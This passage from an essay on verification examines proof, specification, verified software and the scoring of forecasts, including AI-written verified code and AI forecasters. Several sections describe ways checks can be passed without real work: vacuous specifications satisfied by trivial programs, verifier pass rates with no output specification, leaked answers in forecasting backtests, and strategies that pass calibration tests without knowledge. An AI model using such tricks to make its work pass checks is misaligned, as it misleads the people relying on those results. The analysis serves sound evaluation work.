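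DeMillo and Lipton use this history against formal proof, writing that Euler's formula was proved but incorrect. A proof assistant would have required a definition first. With the first definition in the table, the assistant would have rejected Cauchy's proof, because the hollow cube's surface can't be stretched flat. With a definition that allowed only convex solids, someone could have completed a formal proof, and no later counterexample could have overturned it. But that proof wouldn't have given anyone a reason to study picture frames. Mathematicians learned from them that each hole through a solid lowers the total by 2, so the formula became a way to count holes.

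### Do axioms describe mathematical truth or create it?

Gödel and the philosopher George Boolos thought there is one notion of set, which the axioms describe. On this view, the continuum hypothesis is either true or false, but the present axioms don't settle which. A checked proof is evidence that its theorem is true, if the axioms are true.

The other view, which Shapiro traces to Hilbert, is that any consistent set of axioms defines a legitimate theory. Mathematicians treat geometry this way, studying both flat and curved spaces without asking which geometry is true. On this view, a checked proof shows only what follows from the chosen axioms.

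Shapiro tentatively suggests that the idea of a collection was once as unsettled as that of a polyhedron. The idea of "same size" is a related case. People used to accept both that a part is smaller than the whole and that two collections are the same size if their members pair off exactly. These principles conflict for infinite collections. The even numbers are only some of the whole numbers, but every whole number n pairs off with the even number 2n. Georg Cantor's theory kept the second principle and dropped the first. Paolo Mancosu has since described a consistent but less elegant theory that keeps the first principle instead.

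Consistency seems too weak a standard for arithmetic, however. *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* (2026) considers the view that every consistent theory of arithmetic is legitimate and finds it coherent but "theoretically idle". For example, Gödel's work shows that if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it stays consistent when we add the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. We can then prove in the new theory that a proof of 0 = 1 from Peano's axioms exists, but nobody could ever write one down.

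For many theorems, the two views make no practical difference. If Fermat's Last Theorem were false, some four whole numbers would violate it, and Lean could confirm this by arithmetic. That would contradict the proof Lean has already accepted, so if Lean's axioms are consistent, the theorem is true. The same reasoning would apply to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because a finite calculation could confirm a zero in the wrong place. But no calculation could expose a mistake about the continuum hypothesis. If someone proved it from a new axiom, Gödel would ask whether the axiom was true, while a follower of Hilbert would ask only whether it was consistent and useful.

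### Birds that don't fly and flights that don't exist

New facts can overturn a reasonable conclusion about the world even if every premise was true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) gives the standard example. Tweety is a bird and birds usually fly, so we conclude that Tweety flies. If we then learn that Tweety is a penguin, we withdraw the conclusion, although both premises are still true.

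"All birds fly" would make the argument deductive, but it is false. We could list exceptions, such as penguins, kiwis and birds with broken wings, but we would never be sure that the list was complete. Logicians have instead designed systems with rules like these:

- If Tweety is a bird, and nothing shows that Tweety is a penguin, then Tweety flies.
- If Tweety is a penguin, then Tweety is a bird and doesn't fly.

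A program can apply these rules mechanically. If it is given only the fact that Tweety is a bird, the first rule applies. If it is also given the fact that Tweety is a penguin, only the second does. But "nothing shows" refers to all the facts the program has, so it has to check the first rule again whenever it is given a new one. Sometimes the rules conflict. Richard Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican, and if Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually aren't, a cautious reasoner draws no conclusion about whether Nixon was a pacifist.

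Databases often rely on the closed-world assumption, which is that anything they don't list is false. A travel agent who finds no direct flight from Oshkosh to Minsk tells the customer that there isn't one. This is reasonable if airlines enter every flight, though a single new entry would reverse the answer. The same assumption would be dangerous with a patient's medical record, where a blank under "allergies" may mean only that nobody asked.

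### When words run out

Even a complete list of facts would not settle every question, because it may be unclear whether our words apply to a new case. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this open texture in 1945. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) quotes his examples. If the cat next door grew to a gigantic size or came back to life after dying, would it still be a cat? If a substance passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation, would it be gold?

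Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but we can fix that by agreeing that it means at least 1.835 metres. We can't prevent open texture in the same way, because we don't know which cases will surprise us. Waismann thought mathematical terms were immune, but the example of "polyhedron" suggests that they are immune only once someone has defined them exactly.

Some philosophers think "gold" is immune too. Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke argued that such words refer to whatever shares the underlying nature of the usual samples, so chemists could discover whether the strange substance was gold. This is plausible for gold, which has a known atomic number, but the argument doesn't work for "chair" or "house". *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* also criticises Waismann for not separating questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. We need evidence to know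 whether there is an animal next door, but whether a giant that rises from the dead counts as a cat depends at least partly on what "cat" means.

### Chess, tax and contracts

Chess is close to a closed system. The rules determine every legal move, so a program can check the record of a game as a kernel checks a proof. But tournaments also involve events other than moves, such as a phone ringing or a sleeve knocking over a piece. The international chess federation acknowledges in its laws that they can't cover every situation, and directs arbiters to reason from similar cases.

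Tax codes also list their categories in advance. British sales tax exempts cakes but not chocolate-covered biscuits, and in 1991 a tribunal had to decide which a Jaffa Cake was. It has a sponge base and a chocolate top, and shops sell it beside the biscuits. The tribunal ruled that it was a cake, partly because it goes hard when stale, whereas a biscuit goes soft. Parliament could still change the answer, since a later law normally overrides an earlier one. Adding a law can therefore cancel a conclusion that followed from the old laws, which adding an axiom never does.

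Legislators can also fill a gap in a definition once they know about it. The meaning of "mother" seemed clear until one woman could provide an egg and another could carry the child. British law now treats the woman who carries the child as the mother.

The parties to a contract can try to list everything that might go wrong, but they may miss something. In 1861 two men hired a London music hall for four concerts, and it burned down before the first. The contract had no provision for fire. In 1863 the court decided that both sides had assumed the hall would still exist, and released them from the agreement.

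## Which of these features does software have?

Software leaves less to interpretation than a contract does, because a programming language has an exact grammar and logicians can write down exact rules for what each instruction does. Under those rules a program is a formal object, like a derivation, so people can state and prove theorems about it. Lean, Rocq and Isabelle check these proofs with the same kernels they use for mathematics.

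### What should a sorting program do?

A specification is a formal statement of what a program is supposed to do. Suppose a program has to sort lists of numbers, so that 3, 1, 3 becomes 1, 3, 3. The specification has to require more than that the numbers in the output never decrease. A program that always returns an empty list would meet that condition, because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

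| Specification | An output for 3, 1, 3 that passes |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | An empty list |
| It is in order and as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| It is in order, as long as the input, and contains the same numbers | 1, 1, 3 |
| It is in order, and each number appears as often as in the input | 1, 3, 3 |

The last version allows only one output for each list. It still doesn't limit running time, so a program could satisfy it by trying every arrangement until it found one in order. A list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements.

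One method that meets the full specification sets the first number aside, sorts the rest in the same way, then puts it back just before the first number that is at least as big, or at the end if there is none. The proof needs two lemmas, that inserting a number this way keeps an ordered list in order and that it adds the number without changing the others. An empty list is already sorted. If the method works for lists of some length, then by the lemmas it works for lists one longer. The proof therefore covers every list, while a test suite covers only the lists that someone tried.

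*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the empty list. A program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the answer be at least zero. A program that always returns 0 meets this specification, even though the correct answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

### Proof-carrying code

A stranger's program might read private data or overwrite part of the operating system. A digital signature would show who wrote it, but even trustworthy programmers make mistakes. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula proposes that the programmer attach a proof that the program is safe.

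1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, which lists what the program may do and what it can assume when it starts.
2. The author proves that the program obeys the policy, and sends the program and the proof together.
3. The recipient's computer reads the program and calculates a formula called the verification condition. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
4. A small checker confirms that the attached proof proves this formula.
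5. The recipient runs the program as often as they like, without further safety checks.

For example, the policy might let a program read memory addresses 0 to 999. The program makes sure that r is between 0 and 900, then reads address r + 8. The verification condition is that if r is between 0 and 900, then r + 8 is between 0 and 999, which is easy to prove. If an attacker changes the 8 to 200, the recipient's computer calculates a new condition, which has no proof because it is false when r = 900 (the address would be 1,100). If the attacker changes the 8 to 16 and supplies a proof that passes, the new program is safe too. The recipient therefore doesn't need to know who wrote the program or whether anyone altered it.

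In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee applied the idea to packet filters, which are small programs that select network messages. Necula reports that their filters ran faster than similar ones made with other techniques. But safety is only part of what users want, since a filter that discards every message is also safe.

In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) tried to make the trusted part of such a system as small as possible. They got it below 2,700 lines, while the Java systems they compared it with had 50,000 to 200,000 trusted lines. The specification takes up 1,865 of their lines because defining "safe" requires describing what each instruction does on a particular processor. A reader checking a formal statement in mathematics checks definitions of things like prime numbers, but here the reader also has to check the description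 of the processor against the manufacturer's manual.

### Certificates from solvers

Many verification tools pass the hard reasoning to a solver, a program that searches for ways to satisfy a set of conditions. Solvers are large and use many clever shortcuts, so they can have bugs. If a solver finds values that work, anyone can check them. If it reports that none exist, it can supply a certificate of this that can also be checked.

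The eight satisfiability clauses from earlier had exactly one solution, and adding a ninth clause, "not a or b or not c", left none. A solver could give a four-line proof of this. For each new line, the checker assumes the line is false, works out which values this forces, and looks for a clause that those values break.

| New line | Suppose | Forced values | Broken clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| not a or not d | a and d are true | b is true, from "not a or b or not d"; c is true, from "not a or c or not d" | not b or not c or not d |
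| not a | a is true | d is false, from the first line; b is false, from "not a or not b or d"; c is true, from "b or c or d" | not a or b or not c |
| not d | d is true | a is false, from the second line; b is true, from "a or b or not d"; c is true, from "a or not b or c" | not b or not c or not d |
| No solution | nothing more | a and d are false, from the second and third lines; c is false, from "a or not c or d"; b is false, from "a or not b or c" | b or c or d |

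The checker doesn't have to search for a proof, so it can be a short program, and people have proved some of these checkers correct in proof assistants. But the certificates can be very large. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to settle a problem about Pythagorean triples, and the certificate took up 200 terabytes.

Many tools for verifying programs don't save a certificate. Verus, which verifies Rust programs, relies on its solver's result. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that nobody can recheck this result outside Verus. Their tool translates Rust programs into Lean and produces proofs that anyone can recheck from the file. A solver may also run out of time after a small change to the code or an update to the solver, even though the program is still correct.

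### Functions as lemmas

Programmers split programs into functions, and a verifier can check each one separately, as a kernel does with lemmas. A search function's specification might require a sorted list, and a sorting function's specification might guarantee one. To check a program that sorts a list and then searches it, the verifier needs only these specifications, not the code inside either function. If someone later writes a faster sorting function with the same specification, only that function needs a new proof.

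This works less well for properties that depend on the whole system, such as total memory use, and is harder when parts of a program run at the same time. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, describe a program for a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. Its threads share some memory, and one thread can overwrite a value before another has read it unless the program makes them wait for each other. Without the wait, the program can still pass every test, because the threads on a particular chip may happen to finish in a safe order. The researchers' verification tool, LARK, rejected this version because it requires a proof that no such conflict can occur in any order.

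### Where verified programs go wrong

CompCert is a compiler for the programming language C, and Xavier Leroy and his colleagues proved most of it correct in Rocq. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested it against ordinary compilers. They generated random C programs that each had a single correct result, compiled them with different compilers and compared what the compiled programs did. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers. In CompCert, they found bugs in the part that read the C code, which nobody had verified at the time. They also found that its formal description of one processor left out a limit on the size of a number. After about six years of processor time, they had found no errors in CompCert's verified optimisation steps, but they had found errors in the optimisation steps of every other compiler they tested.

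Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2017 when they examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers have to agree. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. None was in the verified protocols that the computers used to coordinate. Most were in unverified code that connected the systems to the network and disk, and the rest were in specifications and verification tools.

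The most recent case is lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. (A program that returned its input unchanged would satisfy this too, so the theorem doesn't show that the data gets any smaller.)

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip in April 2026. The author asked a Claude agent to look for faults, after removing the theorems and documentation so that it wouldn't know the code was verified. In one night the agent set up 105,823,818 runs on deliberately strange inputs and found two bugs.

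- The part that opens ZIP archives believed whatever file size the archive gave. A 156-byte archive that claimed to hold several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. Nobody had proved anything about this part.
- Lean's runtime, the software that supports every running Lean program, miscalculated how much memory to reserve. It needs n + 24 bytes to store n bytes, but its 64-bit numbers start again from 0 at 2⁶⁴. For n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, it therefore reserved only 23 bytes, and the program could then write past the end.

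The tests found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, so verification seems to work very well where people apply it. But users run the whole program, including the parts without proofs. The second bug also affected other Lean programs, regardless of how thorough their proofs were.

### Verified code written by AI

Verified software used to be rare because the proofs took experts years. AI has quickly changed this, and researchers measure the change with standard sets of tasks called benchmarks.

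*VERINA* (Ye et al., 2026) tested models on small programming tasks in Lean. The best model, OpenAI's o3, proved only 4.9% of the theorems on its first attempt. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi et al., 2026) collected 1,006 programming-competition problems. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of them in one attempt. It wrote an adequate specification for 57.2% and a proof for 13.8%, and did all three together for 6.8%.

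Five months later, Serbanuta and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the specifications and code for these problems and let it retry with feedback from Lean. It proved all 1,325 theorems for a total of $1,792. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, reports similar success on 100 proofs from existing software projects, again with the statements supplied.

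*P³* (2026) also requires models to write the code, and *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) requires them to write the specification as well. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested all three stages on CLEVER, a set of 161 tasks in Lean.

| Tasks | What the model wrote | Success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriContest, one attempt | Specification, code and proof | 6.8% | Xie and colleagues |
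| Three sets of tasks in C | Specification, code and proof | 44.5%, 58.7% and 80.0% | *From Natural Language to Verified C* |
| CLEVER, by its own scoring rule | Specification, code and proof | Up to 36.6% | Sosso and colleagues |
| CLEVER, tasks without faults | Specification, code and proof | Up to 96.2% | Sosso and colleagues |
| VERINA | Code and proof | Up to 74.6% | *P³* |
| Existing software projects | Proof | 93–100% | Lwin |
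| VeriContest, repeated attempts | Proof | 100% | Serbanuta and colleagues |

The figures for different benchmarks aren't directly comparable, and several come from models that now have stronger successors. Given a correct specification, the best models can now complete most of the proofs these benchmarks require. Getting the specification right is a bigger problem, even for the people who design the benchmarks. Sosso and colleagues found faults in the reference specifications for 80 of CLEVER's 161 tasks, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. CLEVER requires a model's specification to be provably equivalent to the reference, so a correct specification can fail if the reference is faulty. AI agents judged whether the specifications behind the 96.2% figure were valid.

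Xie and colleagues tested their own specifications by running them on wrong answers. One task was to find the first and last positions of a number in a list, and to return −1 twice if the number was missing. The original specification also accepted −9 and −8. They found and corrected 60 incomplete specifications this way.

A high pass rate can hide how little there was to prove. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced a published system that generates verified code, and the verifier accepted 99.1% of its programs on one benchmark. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no formal specification of their output, so the verifier had confirmed little more than that they would finish without certain errors. Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires each program to refer to a separate specification, yet 11–15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests.

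Most paid programming involves changing large existing programs, where nobody supplies a specification. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) provides formal specifications for 500 problems that users had reported in Python software. One problem was a chart that cut off part of its data. The specification for this problem requires the chart's boundary to enclose every point and to touch a point on each side. Without the second condition, a chart a thousand times too wide would pass.

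Ma and colleagues then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to fix the problems. About a quarter of the fixes that passed all the hidden tests still failed on some other input. Giving the model a correct formal specification raised its success rate from 85% to 95%. When it had to write its own, it did no better than without one, and only 56% of those specifications passed an AI audit. The faulty specifications usually covered only part of the required behaviour, like the sorting specification that didn't mention the numbers.

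### Listing what remains to trust

Some teams publish a list of assumptions with their proofs. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed an Isabelle proof about seL4, an operating system core written in about 8,700 lines of C. They said they had assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code, some short sections of assembly language and the cache management were correct. In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Klein removed the compiler from this list by checking that the compiled program behaved as the C code required.

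LARK proves that a GPU program computes the same thing as a simpler reference program, and it lists the assumptions behind each theorem. These include that LARK's description of the GPU is accurate, that its formal version of the reference program is right and that Lean works. The list also discloses that the theorem treats arithmetic as exact, so rounding errors still need ordinary tests. LARK's developers tested each operation in the GPU description on a real GPU with random numbers.

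LARK verified nine of ten programs from widely used AI software, after small adaptations, so the theorems are about the adapted versions. LARK rejected the tenth because one thread could read a value while another was changing it. The program never used that value, so the conflict was harmless.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) extends this kind of accounting to a processor design. Hickey, an expert in formal methods, worked with Claude agents for five weeks and recorded which checker covered each link in the chain. Lean's kernel checked that certain generated parts of the design met their specifications. Solvers checked that later versions of the design, in the formats that chip-making software uses, were equivalent to the earlier ones. In the version submitted in August 2026, 288 of the 902 one-bit memory cells came from the parts Lean had checked, and AI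 agents wrote the rest directly. The manufacturer expects to deliver the chip in May 2027, so nobody has been able to test the final link, from the design to a working device.

### Can anyone prove what a machine will do?

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988 that this link can never be part of a proof. A proof about a program uses axioms that describe an abstract machine, and its conclusion applies to any machine that satisfies them. But a running program is a physical process. Only observation can show whether a real chip satisfies the axioms, and it can't establish that the chip always will. Fetzer concluded that even in theory, no proof can guarantee how a program will perform. His objection would apply even if everyone read such proofs, whereas DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis had objected that nobody does.

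For example, Appel and colleagues' specification treats memory as a list of values that change only when an instruction writes to them. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that on many ordinary memory chips, repeatedly reading one row can change bits in the rows beside it, because the rows are so close together. A program could therefore obey the rule against writing outside its own area and still alter someone else's data. In 2015 engineers at Google used this effect to take control of a computer.

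Supporters of verification can accept all of this, because the proof still shows that if the program misbehaves, one of the assumptions is false. Engineers then have much less to investigate than the whole program, and they can test the assumptions directly, as LARK's developers did. They can also replace an assumption with a proof, as the seL4 team did for the compiler. One description of a processor can serve every program that runs on it, so careful tests of that description benefit them all.

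I think this reply answers the practical objection but leaves Fetzer's main point standing.

Nobody had thought to write down the assumption that reading memory leaves neighbouring memory unchanged. Lean's `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, but no command can list every physical assumption a running program depends on.

Proof checkers also depend on hardware, but the hardware has to work only while the checker runs, and mathematicians can repeat the check on another machine. A pacemaker's software, by contrast, depends on one chip working for years.

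## Can forecasts be checked in bulk when single forecasts cannot?

One wrong output shows that a program has a bug. But a dry day doesn't show that a 70% forecast of rain was wrong, because about three in ten good 70% forecasts should end that way. Rain wouldn't show that 70% was right either, since it would also have fitted a forecast of 60% or 95%. One outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%, so checking any other forecast requires scoring many together.

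### Scores that reward honesty

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) defines the two most useful scores. The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better, and the maximum is 0.

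| Forecast of rain | Brier, if it rains | Brier, if dry | Logarithmic, if it rains | Logarithmic, if dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | −∞ |

The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. If a forecaster gives an event a 100% chance and it doesn't happen, their average score becomes infinitely bad, however good their other forecasts are.

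Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. For the Brier score, suppose you believe that the chance of rain is q, and you report p. Your expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on your report, so your expected score is best when p = q. Any other report makes it worse by (p − q)².

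Some reasonable-looking scores fail this test. One is the plain distance between p and y, where lower is better. If you believe the chance of rain is 70%, reporting 70% has an expected score of 0.42, but reporting 100% has an expected score of 0.30, so you do better by exaggerating. Another is accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, which gives the same credit for 51% as for 99%.

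### Calibration isn't enough

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecasts imply, so that it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the average Brier score into three parts, one of which measures calibration:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, put all the questions with the same forecast into one group.

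- Reliability is the squared gap between each group's forecast and how often its events happened, averaged over all the questions. Despite the name, lower is better, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster has 0.
- Resolution is the squared gap between how often each group's events happened and how often events happened overall, averaged in the same way. Higher is better, because it means that the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones.
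- Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is how often events happened overall. It is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

*Calibeating* (2022) compares two rain forecasters in a case where it rains on every odd day and no even day. One forecasts 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, while the other always forecasts 50%, and both are perfectly calibrated. The table adds a third forecaster who is not perfectly calibrated.

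| Odd days | Even days | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

The third forecaster is too cautious but far more useful than the second. Paleka and colleagues give a similar example about electing a pope from 100 cardinals. Someone who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Someone who gives five favourites 10% each and the others 0.5% each is badly calibrated if one of the favourites wins, because 20% of the cardinals given a 10% chance won. But the forecast with favourites has a better Brier score, at 0.0085 compared with 0.0099.

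### How many questions are enough?

Suppose events of some kind happen 80% of the time. One forecaster always says 80% and another always says 70%. By the formula above, the first should do better by (0.7 − 0.8)², or 0.01 per question, but results on single questions vary much more than this.

- If the event happens, the scores are 0.04 and 0.09, so the better forecaster gains 0.05.
- If it doesn't, the scores are 0.64 and 0.49, so the better forecaster loses 0.15.

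The standard deviation of this difference is 0.20 × √(0.8 × 0.2), which is 0.08. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.08/√n. For 0.01 to be two standard errors, √n has to be 16, so n has to be 256.

Even with 256 questions, the observed difference between the two forecasters' scores would fall below two standard errors about half the time by chance. It would take more than 500 questions to have an 80% chance of a difference larger than two standard errors. With only 50 questions, the worse forecaster would get the better score about 19% of the time.

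If the true rate is q and the worse forecaster always says r, the same calculation gives

n = 16q(1 − q) / (q − r)²

so halving the gap between the forecasters means asking four times as many questions.

### Passing a test without knowing anything

Suppose a test requires only that a forecaster's average forecast match the long-run frequency of rain. Someone could pass by forecasting 100% after every rainy day and 0% after every dry one, because these forecasts repeat the actual weather a day late. If it rains every other day, the same person would fail a calibration test, which is stricter, because every day they gave a 100% chance of rain would be dry.

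But in 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that someone who knows nothing about the weather can also pass a calibration test, whatever the weather does. Foster later published a simple version of the method. Suppose it has rained on more than 40% of the days with a 40% forecast, and on fewer than 50% of the days with a 50% forecast. The forecaster picks one of the two at random for today. If it rains, a 50% forecast improves the record and a 40% forecast worsens it. If it stays dry, the reverse happens. With the right odds, the two effects cancel on average. Unless some forecast already has a good record, the forecaster can always find a neighbouring pair where the lower forecast has had too much rain and the upper one too little. This is because a 0% forecast can only be wrong by having too much rain, and a 100% forecast by having too little, so the error must switch direction somewhere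 in between.

The result depends on several assumptions.

- The forecaster can choose at random. Otherwise, an opponent who controlled the weather could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry the rest of the time.
- The weather can depend on past forecasts, but not on today's random choice.
- The forecaster knows in advance which test to expect.
- The record is long, since a short one can look bad by chance.

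Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) explain in *A nonmanipulable test* that later work extended the result to the broad class of tests that use only the outcomes and the forecasts actually made. They construct a test to which the result does not apply, but the forecaster must first provide a complete theory that gives a probability for every day after every possible history. But for any finite list of ways the weather might work, an ignorant forecaster can still find a strategy that would very probably pass under all of them. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the test with a contract whose payment depends on the outcomes, and examines whether the forecaster would sign it.

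Comparing rival forecasters on the same questions avoids part of the problem. Foster and Vohra's strategy makes the reliability term small but provides no resolution. Because the Brier score is proper, nobody has a better expected score than a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, so an ignorant rival should fall behind over a long record. But the comparison shows only who did better, and the winner may still know very little. An ignorant forecaster can also copy a rival's answers if they are visible.

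### AI forecasters against experts

*ForecastBench* (2024) describes the best known comparison of AI systems with people in forecasting, a continuing test that uses only questions whose answers nobody knows yet. At first, language models did worse than superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Comparing the top system, from the company Cassi AI, with the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data gave little reason to think that either was more accurate.

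Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to update them. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute also warns that the comparison gets less reliable with time. The AI systems have answered different questions from the humans, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty.

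Half of the questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and forecasters see the market's price, which works as a probability. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with that price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than they would have by copying it, and none did significantly better after correction for the 527 tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, but only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had been settled.

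Dominus also reports the scores of the institute's own models on the same questions, with and without the price. On a scale where a perfect forecaster gets 100 and someone who always says 50% gets 50, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. A high score on these questions may therefore depend a lot on the people who set the price.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison, FutureEval. Its professional forecasters (Pros) and the bots answer the same questions in the same period, and the bots can't see the Pros' answers. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for what happened to the Pro team's. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the averages so far.

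| Season | Bot team's score | Bots' equivalent when Pros gave the outcome 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The Pros' lead in the last two seasons could easily be due to chance. The spring comparison used 99 questions, and its 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, or about 57% to 61% on the scale used in the last column. That interval excludes a gap as large as the one in 2025. The best individual forecasters are still human. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

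Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. The FutureEval results support the weaker claim, that they equal the best humans, at least for teams and for events a few months away.

### When the answer leaks

These tests take months, so developers often use backtesting, in which they ask a model about past events as if they hadn't happened yet. The answers can leak in ways that are easy to miss. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. Given a test date of 2025, a model can deduce that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been confirmed until she turned 100 in 2026. In one set they examined, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early and could be answered by this kind of deduction, without forecasting. Search engines also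 leak later information. When they searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020, they got pages about US politics, although the date became famous only after the attack on the Capitol in 2021.

A model's training data may also include the outcome it is asked to forecast. The usual check compares its scores on events before and after its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tried a similar comparison on five leading models, using only questions settled at least 30 days after each model's training data ended. No model could have memorised an answer, but four of the five scored suspiciously better on the older questions. Models have more information about the period just before their training data ends, so they forecast the following months better, and the comparison can't distinguish this from memorisation.

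Even a partial leak can greatly improve a forecast's score. Suppose an honest forecast would have been 40%, the event happened, and partly leaked news moves the model's forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%. The Brier score falls from 0.36 to 0.09, which is three quarters of the improvement a full leak would give. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't distinguish leaks from skill. They propose using outside information, such as the results of a second model whose training ended before any of the events.

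### Many questions, one cause

The figure of 256 assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose a contest in September 2024 asked 100 questions about 2025, and the answers all depended on who won the US presidential election. An honest forecaster who thought the race was even would say 50% each time and score 0.25. A gambler who picked a winner and answered every question with 0% or 100% would score either 0 or 1. The gambler's expected score of 0.5 is twice as bad, but he beats the honest forecaster half the time. A proper score therefore encourages honesty only if forecasters care more about their average score than about finishing first. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted to choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning.

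Weaker connections between questions also reduce the information they give. If the score differences on any two questions have a correlation of c, then n questions give only as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 256 questions give as much information as fewer than ten independent ones.

In October, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts about AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Of Todd's own five formal forecasts, three had outcomes that were within his range or on course to be, and two had outcomes that came much sooner than he expected. He thought AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and it reached 94%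 by September.

But benchmark scores and company revenue both depend heavily on how fast AI improves. Todd says he wasn't sure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the fast and slow trends, and that one judgement affected several answers. If progress had slowed, the optimists would probably have come last and the superforecasters first. The record is good evidence that AI improved faster than most people expected, but much weaker evidence about whose next forecast to believe.

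Evidence from separate years is more independent. Alexander reports that the best forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI every year. This summer they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in 2026. Todd dates the first solution to September, when OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. Events rated at 5% sometimes happen, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest a bias.

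Counting related forecasts differently can also change the grade. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted very rapid AI progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's co-authors, found that AI had moved at 58–66% of the predicted pace when the predictions were grouped by category. When every prediction was counted separately, the average was 75% and the median 84%.

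### Checks that need no outcome

People can find some mistakes in forecasts before the outcomes are known. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) lists rules that probabilities must obey, including these four.

| Questions | Rule | Forecasts that break it |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | The probabilities add up to 1 | Rain 60%, no rain 50% |
| Two wordings of one question | The probabilities are equal | "Ann wins" 60%, "Ann's opponents all lose" 70% |
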